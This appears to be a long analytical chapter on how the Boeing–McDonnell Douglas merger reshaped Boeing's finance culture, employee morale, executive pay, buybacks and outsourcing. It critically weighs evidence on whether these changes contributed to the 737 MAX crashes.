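Stonecipher once asked in the 737 factory how much money Boeing had in the fuselage in front of him, and nobody knew. He complained that a question about aerodynamics would bring twenty people to his door within an hour, while a question about cost took thirty days and the answer might be wrong. Some of this was deliberate, because Boeing had not trusted even its line managers with cost information. Stonecipher wanted the company to close its books within ten days of the end of each quarter instead of three weeks. Condit at first thought this too ambitious, but he ordered it.

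Stonecipher's biggest move was to hire a new chief financial officer, Debby Hopkins, from General Motors Europe. At a retreat in the California desert in 1999, she taught Boeing's managers about return on assets, which is profit divided by the assets used to earn it, and economic profit, which is profit minus a charge for the capital used in the business. For example, a parts plant that uses $100 million of capital and earns $6 million makes an economic loss of $4 million if investors require a 10% return. Her charts showed the "levers" that move a company's market value. According to Useem, the managers became more receptive to the subject once they saw the share price as another engineering problem.

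Her models let Boeing chart, for the first time, which programmes created value and which destroyed it. The 717, a small jet inherited from McDonnell Douglas, was among those that destroyed value. So were some of Boeing's own parts plants, which the company soon planned to sell off or consolidate. The method didn't favour either company's products, but it did favour work that needed less equipment, because a plant full of expensive machinery has to earn more to show a positive result.

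Mulally applied the new thinking every Thursday, when he and his managers spent from eight in the morning until six in the evening going through a colour-coded spreadsheet of material costs, inventory turnover, overtime, defects and other measures. He loved it, saying "The data will set you free". Seddik Belyamani, the head of airliner sales, said that two years earlier he would not have had a clue about some of the financial concepts. He said Boeing was no longer selling aircraft for fun, and called this "the big cultural change".

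Belyamani's remark is useful because it places the measures first and the new way of talking within about two years after them, as Andrew Hopkins's structure-first theory would predict. But a sales chief speaking to *Fortune* knows that his bosses will read the article, so he was unlikely to call the charts a waste of time. The spreadsheet tracked defects as well as money, so it is not straightforward evidence that finance drove out quality, but it would not show a design flaw that nobody had yet noticed.

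Debby Hopkins left after 16 months, in April 2000, and Sears replaced her despite having no direct experience in finance. A union leader took the appointment as a sign of "who in the hell was controlling this company". But Hopkins had come from neither of the merged companies, and Boeing kept using her methods after she left. It taught them to other managers at a leadership centre that Stonecipher had planned near St. Louis while McDonnell Douglas was still independent, and that he had modelled on General Electric's. Condit often played a Wall Street analyst in a business simulation there, and seemed to enjoy tearing into the pretend chief executives over their earnings.

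Jim Collins gave the best-known warning. *Built to Last*, the bestseller he co-wrote about enduringly successful companies, had used Boeing as a model and McDonnell Douglas as its less successful comparison. Collins told Useem that Boeing had been great because it understood that engineering drove it, not finance. If the merger was really a reverse takeover, he said, Boeing was "doomed to mediocrity".

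The critics in Useem's article feared that Boeing would stop building bold aircraft, and none of them predicted that it would build an unsafe one. Collins's warning was conditional and concerned mediocre products, and he had a book to defend, though people now quote him as if he had foreseen the 737 MAX. His point that analysts would have talked Boeing out of its first jetliner is a good one, but it concerns the willingness to take commercial risks. The testimony of 2000 is thus strong evidence that priorities were changing, but it offers very little evidence about whether safety would suffer.

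### The engineers' strike of 2000

For decades, the union for Boeing's engineers, the Society of Professional Engineering Employees in Aerospace (SPEEA), had behaved more like a debating society than a union. Many of Boeing's top managers had once belonged to it. In February 2000 it began the first major strike in its 56-year history. The strike lasted 40 days and delayed the delivery of at least 50 aircraft.

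Relations with the workforce had been getting worse since the merger. Stonecipher pushed for a tougher line, Boeing adopted the slogan "Less family, more team", and the company stopped automatically giving one union what another had won. According to Useem, the strikers wanted respect and more exciting assignments as well as better benefits. The union's leader, Charles Bofferding, described their aim in grander terms: "We were fighting to save Boeing."

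Later writers often leave out the dispute over benefits. A post-crash account quoted on DSHR's Blog (2019) describes the strike as being about "the McDonnell deal's fallout" and says that the engineers won on material terms but "lost the culture war". Bofferding had an obvious interest in that version, since a fight over a company's culture attracts more sympathy than a fight over benefits. Stonecipher had the opposite interest, and he told Useem that nobody at Boeing lacked respect for the union. The engineers' forty days without pay show that they cared a great deal about something, but not what it was, and each of them could have had a different mix of reasons.

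The strike is more informative about timing. In 2000, three years after the merger, many of Boeing's engineers still wanted what they had wanted before it, while managers had new measures and a new vocabulary. Boeing's own surveys showed morale falling over the same period. If McDonnell Douglas's values had already spread to the engineers, they would have had much less to be angry about. The evidence fits the structure-first reading better than a culture-first reading in which beliefs spread through the whole company early. It also fits a remark by an admirer of Stonecipher, who told The Seattle Times two years after the strike that toughness takes "years and years" to permeate an organization's culture.

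The engineers were not necessarily right about the business. They most wanted an aircraft like Airbus's planned superjumbo, the A3XX, and most analysts applauded Boeing for holding back. Airbus built the A3XX as the A380 and stopped production in 2021. Engineers can be wrong about the market and right about a safety risk, but the dispute in 2000 was mainly about the market.

### "That was the intent"

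Stonecipher came back to Boeing as chief executive in December 2003, after a run of scandals over defence contracts. In the Los Angeles Times' *Some Hail, Some Fear Return of Boeing Ex-Exec*, a union spokesman recalled that there had been "no love lost" between Stonecipher and the engineers during the strike. Asked about restructuring, Stonecipher said he would tell people to stop seeing ghosts around the corner.

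Two months later he gave the *Chicago Tribune* the most quoted sentence in the debate. He said that changing Boeing's culture "was the intent", so that it would be "run like a business rather than a great engineering firm". He immediately added that Boeing was a great engineering firm, but that people invest in a company to make money. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure printed the full statement in the text of its report and repeated the first part in large type without the qualification.

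The statement is credible evidence of Stonecipher's intent because it matches what he had said in public in 1998. It is much weaker evidence that he succeeded, because he was a chief executive with a reputation for turning companies around, and he was taking credit for a change others had already attributed to him. He also used "culture" loosely. By 2000 he had mostly changed structure and incentives: who ran finance, how quickly the books closed, and which managers lost their jobs. He didn't mention safety, so it is unclear from the statement whether he ever saw a conflict between safety and profit.

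His second term does not entirely fit his image as a man who cared only about cutting costs. He counted the launch of a new airliner, the 7E7 (later the 787), among his main achievements, although he told FlightGlobal that he had loved a faster design and that the choice was "about economics". The engineers who had wanted an all-new aircraft in 2000 now had one, though Boeing was to outsource much of its development. The share price rose about 30% in his first seven months or so. Asked why, he credited clear expectations and a willingness "to tackle any problem that our people identify", according to Carpenter's *Candid talk from Boeing's leader*. His own account is weak evidence that he welcomed bad news, but it does show that he wanted to be seen that way.

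Stonecipher was chief executive for only 15 months. The board asked him to resign in March 2005 over his conduct in an affair with a female executive, The Seattle Times reported in *Boeing forces out CEO Stonecipher for affair* (2005). The analyst Richard Aboulafia used the resignation to question how much chief executives matter. His *April 2005 Letter* (2005) argued that even a genius running the Canadian manufacturer Bombardier could not create its planned C-Series jet without the technology, the money and the market. Bombardier later built the jet and then handed control of the programme to Airbus, so Aboulafia was wrong about what was possible but close to right about the cost. His scepticism is still a reason to be cautious about any account in which one man changes a company of some 200,000 people by force of personality.

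### Accounts written after the crashes

After the 737 MAX crashes, writers looked to the merger years for the origins of Boeing's problems. *The forces behind Boeing's long descent* (Catchpole, 2020), published in the same magazine as Useem's earlier article, traces them to the merger and McDonnell Douglas's "finances-first ethos". Useem returned to the subject in *The Atlantic* in 2019, this time stressing the headquarters move. Peter Robison's book *Flying Blind* (2021) follows the story from the merger years to the 737 MAX.

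These later accounts share some of their evidence, so their agreement is not fully independent. Catchpole, the House Committee's staff and Grunberg all rely on the same sentence from the *Chicago Tribune*, and repeating it does not make the claim better supported. The House staff cite an article from January 2020, ten months after the second crash, for their statement that the merger shifted Boeing's emphasis from engineering to profit.

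Catchpole adds a possible mechanism that does not require any change in engineers' values. The consultant Scott Hamilton told him that the 787's delays and overspending had left Boeing unable to develop another new aircraft in 2011, so it had to put new engines on the 737. On this account, cost-cutting after the merger led to the 737 MAX through a bad product plan, but this does not explain why MCAS relied on one sensor.

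Even before the crashes, critics disagreed about whom to blame. In the title of a 2015 *Forbes* article, Aboulafia accused Jim McNerney, who had never worked for McDonnell Douglas, of treating aviation like any other industry. After 2018, critics traced Boeing's problems to the merger much more often, perhaps because Stonecipher had given them a memorable quotation.

The current and former employees who contacted the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure had first-hand knowledge that the journalists lacked. They remembered a company where safety was always at the forefront of engineering decisions, until schedules and costs began to drive the airliner programmes. They were not a random sample, since they came forward after the investigation began and people with no complaint had little reason to call. Grief and anger may also have led them to remember the old Boeing too favourably,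 and their recollections leave out its parts system and overloaded factories. But they remembered the change as slow, which is consistent with the promotions that followed the merger, the strike of 2000 and the remarks of Stonecipher's admirer in 2002.

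## Surveys of Boeing employees, 1996 to 2016

The people who talked to journalists and congressional staff about Boeing chose to do so, and many spoke after the crashes. A survey can avoid this self-selection and hindsight because researchers choose whom to ask and record their views at the time. The best survey of Boeing employees began before the merger closed and ran for ten years.

### The *Turbulence* study

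In 1996 four researchers began studying Boeing's airliner division: the political scientist Edward Greenberg, the sociologist Leon Grunberg, the psychologist Sarah Moore and the market researcher Patricia Sikora. The US National Institutes of Health paid for the work, according to the University of Puget Sound, where Grunberg and Moore taught. The team published its results in the 2010 book *Turbulence*. According to NW Labor Press' *Why workers fell out of love with Boeing* (2011), the researchers randomly chose about 5,000 of the more than 80,000 Boeing workers around Seattle, from machinists to managers, and ran four mail surveys over the decade. They also held about 60 interviews and 20 focus groups.

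The study's greatest strength is that it includes a survey from before the merger, since most descriptions of the old Boeing rely on memory. But the company was already changing in 1996. It had been sending staff to Japan since 1993 to learn Toyota's *lean production*, which uses less time, space and material, and it was two years into replacing its parts system. According to the book, Boeing had a reputation as an engineers' company only until the late 1980s. If that is right, part of the shift from engineering towards cost came years before the merger, and the first survey was taken partway through that shift.

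### Morale fell, then recovered

*Rough Landings* (Greenberg, Grunberg and colleagues, 2010), a magazine extract from their book, describes a sharp drop in employees' satisfaction and commitment and a surge in stress. Useem reported in October 2000 that 39% of respondents to one of Boeing's own surveys rated it positively as a place to work compared with other companies, down from 61% two years earlier. Employees in Seattle were leaving at double the normal rate.

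Boeing's 61% score dates from about a year after the merger, so it does not measure what employees thought before McDonnell Douglas's managers arrived. The 22-point fall came in the two years when Condit dismissed Woodard, the company cut tens of thousands of jobs and the engineers went on strike. The question also asked employees to compare Boeing with other employers, so the score could have fallen simply because other employers looked better, as they probably did in Seattle near the end of the technology boom.

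Morale then recovered. Greenberg and colleagues link the recovery to the launch of the 787 programme in 2003, which one engineer called the most important change at Boeing in ten years because it showed "faith to invest in the company". *The Changing Workplace and Its Effects* (Grunberg, Moore and colleagues, 2008) followed 525 workers through all four surveys. By the last survey, most of their attitudes towards their jobs and the company had returned to the level of the first. Many of the changes in their health and family lives, both good and bad, lasted.

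Morale rose under Stonecipher and then McNerney, both formerly of General Electric, while Boeing still emphasized financial discipline. This suggests that the merger had not permanently soured employees. The last survey also came shortly after Boeing's finances had improved. Morale seems to have depended more on how Boeing was doing, and on whether it was building a new aircraft, than on where its managers came from.

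However, morale is a poor measure of engineering culture, because engineers can be happy or miserable in their jobs whether or not people at their company look for hidden risks. The recovery in morale is therefore little evidence of whether Boeing's engineers would still have delayed a schedule to run one more test.

The 525 workers also made up only about a tenth of those the team had written to. Because the same people answered every survey, new hires cannot explain the recovery. But the group probably excludes employees who left in disgust or stopped filling in questionnaires.

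Greenberg and colleagues say that around the time of the merger Boeing developed a "culture of fear, distrust and silence", and that it silenced employees who warned early on that the company was handing too much of the 787 to suppliers. They were writing when the 787 was already years late, so they had some hindsight. But Boeing admitted part of the problem, telling The Seattle Times that it was bringing in consultants because employees were sometimes reluctant to speak up or ask for help. That admission, about eight years before the first 737 MAX crash, is good evidence that silence was a known problem by 2010. The claim that the silence began in 1997 depends much more on the researchers' interpretation.

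Many employees blamed Stonecipher personally, though their comments don't show whether they were right. In the 2006 survey, one manager wrote that Boeing had lost its "moral compass" since Stonecipher took over.

### Layoffs hurt more than lean production

The combined workforce shrank by about a third in the six years after the merger, according to the University of Puget Sound. Grunberg told NW Labor Press that managers' "careless, cavalier attitude to layoffs" hurt morale much more than lean production did. He said Boeing had always let people go when orders fell, but layoffs were now part of the business strategy. Employees told the researchers that if they were just a number to Boeing, Boeing was "just a paycheck" to them.

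Useem reported that Boeing had already cut its workforce from 230,000 to 185,000 by October 2000. More than half of the reduction therefore came before the attacks of September 2001, which led to a slump in air travel that would have cost jobs under any management. This supports Grunberg, although Boeing had hired thousands of people during the production crisis of 1997, for which the pre-merger Boeing was largely responsible.

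Lean production changed daily work at least as much as the layoffs did. Assembling a 737 took three shifts 22 days in 1999, but by 2005 it took two shifts 11 days. Grunberg did not think these changes had damaged morale, but Moore recalled more resentment. Workers joked about "flavor of the month" initiatives, including one that required them to sweep their work areas, and thought less of their managers for adopting them. Grunberg and Moore may both be right, since workers can joke about an initiative without becoming less committed to the company.

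Moore thought the team's most powerful evidence was its comparison of people who stayed at Boeing with people who left. After the researchers controlled for age and initial health, those who stayed had more depression and higher blood pressure. Even people who had lost their jobs were often happier and slept better than those who kept theirs. Managers who carried out the layoffs sometimes suffered emotional numbness or stress for up to three years. Moore admitted causes were hard to prove. Those who left were not a random group, and the researchers warned that the result might not hold when jobs were scarcer.

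The effect of the layoffs fits the structure-first reading quite well. Boeing changed how it treated its employees, and their commitment fell afterwards. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, this would be a fall in *v*, the value that an engineer places on work nobody pays her for, caused by the employer's own policy. Grunberg later made much the same argument in KNKX's *New Book Explores Changing Attitudes Among Boeing Workers About The Company*. He said that people do more than their jobs require out of goodwill, and asked what happens when that goodwill disappears.

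Disillusionment among engineers may have contributed to unsafe designs, but the team did not test this. It measured employees' attitudes and health, not whether disillusioned engineers made more mistakes or looked less hard for other people's. None of the surveys of Boeing's employees measured the quality of their engineering, so they cannot be used to determine whether the groups that lost the most morale also produced the most design errors.

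Some employees liked the new Boeing. Moore said a minority thrived, and the University of Puget Sound describes people who were glad to see the end of a paternalistic and somewhat "lazy" culture. Grunberg and Moore found more such employees when they interviewed three dozen current and retired workers for a second book, published in 2015. According to KNKX, people who joined after the merger almost always rated Boeing's culture more highly than those who joined before it. They were also more comfortable with the attention to profit. One called profit the company's number one goal and added, "I don't think there is anything wrong with that."

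This fits Schein's theory that culture changes largely through retirement and hiring, and it would help explain how a change that began in the 1990s could still matter when Boeing committed to the 737 MAX. But three dozen interviews is a small sample, and newcomers may be more cheerful than veterans at almost any company. Ruling that out would have required comparing recruits with veterans at Boeing before the merger.

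### The lack of a comparison company

*Turbulence: Boeing and the State of American Workers and Managers* presents Boeing as an example of what was happening across the country. Grunberg described a general turn towards short-term shareholder value and the end of an unwritten bargain in which hard work earned job security. If that is right, Boeing might have cut jobs and lost its employees' loyalty even without merging with McDonnell Douglas.

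The researchers also give the merger a large share of the blame. This is consistent with a national trend if McDonnell Douglas's managers brought that trend to Boeing, or brought it sooner. Giving the same questionnaire to workers at a similar manufacturer that had not merged could have tested this. The team surveyed only Boeing, where the merger, the layoffs, lean production and the 2001 slump affected the same people within a few years of each other. Four surveys in ten years are too few to separate these effects.

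### The 2016 survey on undue pressure

In November 2016, near the end of the 737 MAX's certification, Boeing surveyed its authorized representatives about *undue pressure*, meaning managers interfering with their work for the FAA. The expert panel that reported in 2024, according to Fortune (2024), and the employee survey described in The Spokesman-Review's *Boeing sets new values after ‘brutal’ employee feedback* both came after the crashes, so they are less useful for explaining them.

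A whistleblower gave the results to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure. Boeing had not included them among the documents it formally handed over, according to Bloomberg's *Congress Eyes Internal Employee Survey in Boeing Max Probe* (2019). The U.S. House of Representatives (2020) printed Boeing's slides with the record of a hearing. By 28 November 2016, 523 people had replied. The slides do not include the number of people Boeing surveyed, so the response rate is unknown.

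| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| I understand how to report undue pressure | 97% |
| I encounter situations where I perceive potential undue pressure | 39% |
| I have experienced undue pressure from beyond my direct reporting line | 24% |
| I am comfortable raising it with my own management | 90% |
| I am confident that the process will deal with the issue | 82% |
| I am concerned about consequences if I report it | 29% |
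| The FAA treats me fairly and professionally | 98% |

Of the 39% who perceived pressure, 20% had felt it once, 65% a few times, 11% several times and 4% frequently. Press reports have sometimes misstated these figures. Fortune (2019) reported that 29% felt pressure, but that was the share who feared consequences. Tangel and Pasztor (2019), in *The Wall Street Journal*, wrote that 15% of respondents had felt pressure several times or frequently. But the 15% is a share of the 39%, which is about 6% of respondents, or around thirty people.

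The 39% is hard to interpret because the statement covered anything the employee perceived as *potential* undue pressure. Boeing's definition of undue pressure was also broad, ranging from threatening a representative to get data approved, or looking for one who would agree with management, to not giving a representative enough time. Respondents' comments often mentioned workload and schedules, and some people wanted a neutral answer, which the questionnaire did not offer. The 24% of representatives who said that somebody outside their own chain of command had put undue pressure on them may be the more worrying figure, since that statement leaves out the word "potential".

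If everyone answered both questions, at least 19% of respondents said both that they were comfortable talking to their managers about pressure and that they feared the consequences of reporting it. These answers can be consistent, because telling a sympathetic boss is easier than filing a formal report. According to the comments, direct managers tended to understand the problem, while senior managers more often caused it.

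The 2016 survey supports the structure-first reading more directly than *Turbulence* does, because fear of consequences is an incentive. The survey cannot show whether that fear was new, because nobody had asked representatives the same questions before the merger.

The survey is weaker evidence about the 737 MAX itself. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure stresses that the survey took place at the height of the aircraft's certification, but it also covered Boeing's other airliners. The comments singled out the 787 and the division that served existing customers, not the 737 MAX. Boeing did not break down the answers by programme, so the 737 MAX's representatives may have been under less pressure than others, or there may have been too few of them to stand out in the results.

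### What Boeing's managers did with the results

Boeing's slides describe a conflict that can arise without anyone having bad values. The company often asked its senior engineers to develop cheaper ways of showing that a design met the rules. Many of them were also authorized representatives, whom the FAA relied on to judge whether such proposals were acceptable. According to the slides, "conflict can occur" when representatives have to develop a proposal and then approve it. Managers could reduce this by giving the two jobs to different people, which is also one of Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies. They could also consider having representatives report to somebody outside the aircraft programme, and could keep inappropriate performance measures out of representatives' goals.

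Those were suggestions. The changes that Boeing listed as under way were mostly to training and procedures:

- It briefed programme leaders on recent cases and revised the training course.
- It wrote a clearer definition of undue pressure and let anyone submit a concern.
- It added interviews with representatives in high-risk areas to its internal audits.
- It planned a more robust way of escalating concerns and an electronic form to track them, both due by mid-2017.

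The list did not include a separate reporting line. Boeing's managers had identified a structural cause and a structural remedy, but they mainly committed to explaining the existing system better.

They may have felt little urgency because the FAA had interviewed about 50 representatives between August 2016 and January 2017 and reported no cases of undue pressure that Boeing had failed to address. This does not necessarily contradict the survey, since representatives might have considered an incident closed or been less candid with a regulator. At the House hearing in October 2019, Muilenburg stressed that 97% of respondents knew how to report pressure, although he had been asked about the 39% who had perceived it. Edmund Giambastiani, a Boeing director who had led a review for the board, said the review found no sign that undue pressure had compromised safety, according to Tangel and Pasztor.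 He was defending a company he helped oversee, but the survey could not disprove his claim because it did not ask whether anyone had approved an unsafe design.

Boeing surveyed its representatives again in 2019, and the results were worse. According to AviationPros' *Boeing Reports Safety Oversight Improved, Though Some Engineers Remain Wary*, 44% reported undue pressure and 37% feared retaliation. After two crashes, people may have been quicker to recognize pressure or more willing to report it. Still, there is no sign that the new training and procedures had reduced the pressure.

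## Company records: pay, spending, outsourcing and lines of authority

In a 2016 survey, Boeing's authorized representatives said that senior managers caused more of the undue pressure than their direct bosses did. Pay records can show what those senior managers stood to gain. American companies have to explain executive pay to shareholders every year in a *proxy statement*, which they send out before the annual meeting, so changes in incentives are much easier to date than changes in belief.

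### What Boeing paid its executives for

In its 1994 proxy statement, Boeing described a long-term pay plan that ran in seven-year cycles to match its strategic plan. Executives gave up part of their bonuses and stock options for "performance shares". Three years later, directors compared the company's progress with the strategic plan and could award up to twice as many shares again, which turned into ordinary stock only after another four years. That timetable suits a business whose products take most of a decade to develop.

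But the old Boeing was already rewarding executives for a higher share price. In December 1993, a year before it first discussed a full merger with McDonnell Douglas, it gave special options on 325,000 shares to Condit, then its president, and Frank Shrontz, whom Condit later succeeded as chief executive. They could not exercise any of the options until the share price, then about $41, had averaged at least $64 for 20 trading days.

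The merger spread this kind of pay to many more executives. Boeing said in its 1998 proxy statement that its directors had reviewed pay for the enlarged company and wanted to tie rewards "more directly to the increase of shareholder value". The new performance shares paid nothing unless the share price rose by 60% within five years, to $81.63. Executives would receive a quarter of their shares at that price, all of them at $97.59 and 125% at $101.95. They would get the stock on the day the price reached each level, so an executive could in principle collect the full award before an aircraft program launched on the grant date had produced a plane in passenger service.

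Boeing's own directors, not McDonnell Douglas's, introduced this scheme. Only one of the compensation committee's five members, John Biggs, came from McDonnell Douglas's board, and three of the other four had already sat on the committee in 1994. The merger seems to have given Boeing's directors a reason to rewrite everyone's pay at once, and they extended a scheme they had tried on two men in 1993 to the whole executive group.

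Annual bonuses changed less at first. For 1997, the committee judged the company on profitability, growth and shareholder value, and on quality, measured by the satisfaction of customers, employees and the community. It judged each division on costs, profit, orders or market share, and progress on projects such as better processes. Neither list included safety. Quality did affect pay. The committee rated it below expectations because of the production crisis, and Condit received 81% of his standard award. After the merger the committee reviewed the bonus scheme and kept its general structure, so the old Boeing is to blame for leaving safety out.

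By the time of the 737 MAX, the measures had become more purely financial and still did not include safety. The economists William Lazonick and Mustafa Erdem Sakinç, writing in The American Prospect in 2019, found that executives' cash bonuses depended on profitability from 2013 to 2016 and on a more complicated set of financial measures in 2017 and 2018. From 2014, much of their long-term pay also depended on how Boeing's total shareholder return (share-price gains plus dividends) compared with that of 24 other companies. Muilenburg made $95.9 million between 2015 and 2018, about half of it from stock and another third from cash bonuses.

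That omission is less serious than it sounds, because fatal crashes are so rare that a bonus for avoiding them would pay out in nearly every year, whatever the managers did. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, the more serious problem is that Boeing strengthened the rewards for what was easy to measure. Sometime between 1998 and 2013 it also lost the quality measure, which was the part of the old scheme most likely to reflect an engineering problem before it became a disaster.

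These schemes covered executives rather than the engineers who design flight-control software. In January 2000, Boeing announced annual cash bonuses for non-union employees if the company met its financial objectives, and Condit hoped the plan would help "boost economic profit" (Boeing, 2000). It did not cover the engineers who went on strike the following month, because they belonged to a union. If financial incentives reached those engineers, it was mostly through their managers, who set schedules, handed out assignments and decided whose concerns deserved another week of work.

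### Buybacks, research and the price of a new aircraft

In a *buyback*, a company buys its own shares. Each remaining share then represents a larger part of the business and usually rises in price, which helps executives whose pay depends on the share price. According to Catchpole, Boeing largely avoided buybacks before the merger, while McDonnell Douglas's board pursued them enthusiastically. Within a year of the merger, they were central to Boeing's strategy. Of the changes in Boeing's finances, this one looks most like a practice adopted from McDonnell Douglas. But buybacks were growing at large American companies, so Boeing might have taken them up anyway.

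Boeing spent $61 billion on buybacks and $29.3 billion on dividends between 1998 and 2018, according to Lazonick's research as reported by INET, the economics institute that funded his work. Most of the buybacks came after 2012.

| Item | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Share buybacks | $43.1 billion | January 2013 to March 2019 |
| Dividends | $17.4 billion | January 2013 to March 2019 |
| Research and development on airliners | $15.7 billion | About six years to 2019 |
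| Estimated cost of an all-new single-aisle family | $10–12 billion | Estimate from 2011 |
| Extra cost of an all-new aircraft over a re-engined 737 | $7 billion | Estimate for the 2011 decision |

Aboulafia (2024), in *April 2024 Letter*, attributes the estimate of $10–12 billion to Boeing's finance chief, James Bell. Lazonick and Sakinç note that the extra $7 billion was about what Boeing later spent on buybacks in an average year. Buybacks and dividends together came to 146% of profits, and Lazonick and Sakinç argue that Boeing covered part of the excess with deposits from airlines that had ordered the 737 MAX. They ask whether executives in effect used the money for a new aircraft to prop up the share price.

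The timing of the buybacks weakens this argument. Hamilton (2023) notes in *Pontifications* that Boeing bought no shares under its repurchase programme in 2011 or 2012. Boeing chose the 737 MAX in August 2011, so the buybacks from 2013 onwards could not have used up money it needed then. If anything, the decision to build the 737 MAX made those buybacks possible.

Lazonick and Sakinç answer that Boeing also spent $11.0 billion on buybacks between 2004 and 2008. It had begun studying a replacement for the 737 in 2005, so with that money it might have had a new design ready to launch when Airbus announced the A320neo. This argument is better than the one about later buybacks, but Boeing's engineers were busy with the 787 in those years, and more money would not have quickly produced a second team.

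A new aircraft would also have taken longer. Larcker and Tayan put the time to design, build and certify one at five to nine years, against three to five for a modified version. Airbus announced more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo in 2011 alone. American Airlines offered to buy 100 re-engined 737s, and Southwest, whose pilots could fly any 737 in its fleet, also wanted Boeing to update the old design. Boeing might have chosen to update the 737 even if it had bought back no shares.

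Boeing did not obviously cut research to pay for buybacks. Its airliner division spent $50.3 billion on research between 1999 and 2023, by Aboulafia's count, or about $2 billion a year. Catchpole's average for the buyback years is higher, at $2.47 billion. The more reasonable complaint is that Boeing could have afforded to spend far more on research. Hamilton, a consultant and longtime critic of Boeing's emphasis on shareholders, told Catchpole that returning only half of its spare cash to them would have left enough to fund "an entire airplane program".

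Economists who defend buybacks say that companies tend to make them when they have no better investment, so shareholders can put the money somewhere more useful (Econlib, *The Economics of Stock Buybacks*, 2023). Boeing had an obvious candidate, a mid-sized airliner to fill the gap between the 737 and the 787, but its leaders put off the decision year after year. After the 787, however, investors had good reason to doubt that Boeing could develop an aircraft for close to the sum it promised.

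Hamilton's column offers a less common defence of the buybacks. The 252.9 million shares that Boeing bought between 2013 and 2019 cost $43.5 billion and would have been worth $52.6 billion in April 2023, a paper gain of $9.1 billion. Boeing had already used some of the shares to fund pensions and could sell the rest to pay off debt. But selling them would mean reissuing them, which would reverse the buyback and reduce existing shareholders' percentage of the company. Boeing owed $57.5 billion at the end of 2022 and was paying about $2.5 billion a year in interest.

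The buybacks are strong evidence of what Boeing's leaders valued, but they do little to explain why MCAS relied on one sensor. Every 737 MAX already carried two, and Boeing could easily have afforded to use both.

### How outsourcing raises return on net assets

Debby Hopkins taught Boeing's managers about the ratio of profit to assets, and *return on net assets* (RONA) is a version of that ratio. A company can raise its RONA by increasing profit or by reducing assets, and reducing assets is often quicker.

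Suppose an aircraft maker earns $1 billion a year on assets of $10 billion, so its return on net assets (RONA) is 10%. It sells its parts plants for $4 billion and gives the money to shareholders. Outside suppliers now make the same parts, but to cover their own profit they charge $200 million a year more than the company spent making them. The company's profit falls to $800 million, yet its RONA rises to 13.3% because its assets have shrunk to $6 billion. A few years later, it finds that supervising suppliers and fixing parts that do not fit costs another $300 million a year. The last column shows Debby Hopkins's other measure, economic profit, with a 10% charge for capital.

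| Stage | Profit | Net assets | RONA | Economic profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes its own parts | $1.0 billion | $10 billion | 10% | $0 |
| Buys parts from suppliers | $0.8 billion | $6 billion | 13.3% | $0.2 billion |
| Hidden costs appear | $0.5 billion | $6 billion | 8.3% | −$0.1 billion |

The sale was defensible on the figures available at the time. The plants earned only $200 million on $4 billion, or 5%, and shareholders might have done better elsewhere. Both measures eventually show the mistake, but managers can collect several years of bonuses based on the second row before anyone sees the third. By then, the plants and the people who knew how to run them are gone.

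### Hart-Smith's warning and the 787

L. J. Hart-Smith, an eminent Boeing structural engineer, made a similar argument at an internal symposium in St. Louis in February 2001. The central claim of *Out-Sourced Profits* (Hart-Smith, 2001) is that a company that gives away work also gives away the profit on it. He suggested that a 5% profit on a quarter of the work was better than 15% on a fiftieth of it. On a $100 million aircraft, the first would bring in $1.25 million and the second $300,000, which would leave little to put toward the next design.

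He also explained why managers might not notice. Outsourcing creates extra work inside the company, such as writing tighter specifications, transporting parts and sending staff to help struggling suppliers. Accountants could not charge these costs to the outsourced work, so they added them to the overhead on the work that remained. The remaining work then looked more expensive than it was, which made it the next candidate for outsourcing.

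Hart-Smith thought RONA might be a worthy overall goal but was "usually meaningless" as a measure of performance. He did not oppose outsourcing in general. He thought specialists should make engines and electronics, and that suppliers should make precision parts if they had expensive machines with time to spare. He praised Boeing's recent redesign of the 737's fuselage joints to suit a new division of work between its factories. He also warned, ten years before Boeing chose to modify the 737 again, that modified versions of old aircraft often cost as much as new ones and carried over the limits of the earlier design.

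Hart-Smith had joined Douglas in 1968, just as it became part of McDonnell Douglas. His main example was the Douglas DC-10, on which he said the suppliers made all the profits while Douglas absorbed the cost overruns. "My motive was simply to save Boeing suffering the same fate as befell Douglas," he wrote to a Seattle Times reporter for *Boeing buzzes about 'source' of work* (2003). His paper supports the claim that Boeing was copying McDonnell Douglas's policies. But McDonnell Douglas also had engineers who objected to those policies, so the usual story of Boeing's engineers against McDonnell Douglas's accountants is too simple.

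When that article appeared in March 2003, Boeing was already planning to outsource more of its next airliner, the 787. Suppliers provided about 64% of the value of its existing models, and engines made up around half of that. Destefani's *A Look at Boeing's Outsourcing Strategy* gives a similar figure, 65–70%, from a manager in Boeing's defence business. On the 787, suppliers would also design large sections and invest their own money. Dan Becker, the vice-president for manufacturing, wanted more "risk-sharing partners" to "dramatically reduce the cost of introducing an airplane". The head of engineering expected the 787 to need half as many engineers as the 777 had.

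Boeing had reasons to outsource besides RONA. It sold 70% of its products abroad, and some foreign customers wanted a share of the work as a condition of buying. It was short of orders after 2001 and faced a stronger Airbus. Wall Street largely dismissed Hart-Smith's paper, which one analyst called "more of a rant than anything", but a business professor who read it for The Seattle Times agreed with its recommendations.

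Some 787 sections from distant suppliers did not fit together, according to an article quoted in Columbia Journalism Review. The plane entered service in 2011, three years late and $25 billion over budget by Catchpole's account. That overrun would have paid for an all-new single-aisle family twice. Grunberg told NW Labor Press that sharing the risk had made Boeing's balance sheet look better "temporarily" (see the second row of the table above).

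James Albaugh, who ran the airliner division by then, conceded much of the case against outsourcing in an interview quoted by Daily Kos, saying, "We went too much with outsourcing." He had read Hart-Smith's paper several years earlier and thought it "pretty prescient", according to *More on Boeing's 787 design process* (2013). Boeing's leaders had therefore heard the argument early enough to act on it. They had reason to favor outsourcing anyway, because its savings would come before its costs.

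Daily Kos holds Stonecipher and Alan Mulally most responsible for the decision. Mulally was a career Boeing engineer who ran the airliner division. But Becker described the plan in March 2003, when Stonecipher had retired as an executive and Condit was still in charge. Stonecipher returned in time to launch the aircraft. If outsourcing was a McDonnell Douglas idea, Boeing's engineers had adopted it by then and were willing to defend it in public.

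### Headquarters and reporting lines

Boeing moved its headquarters from Seattle to Chicago in 2001. The executive who led the move said the company needed a "neutral location" that people would not associate with any one of its main businesses. Larcker and Tayan think the move reduced communication between top executives and the leaders of the airliner division, who stayed near Seattle.

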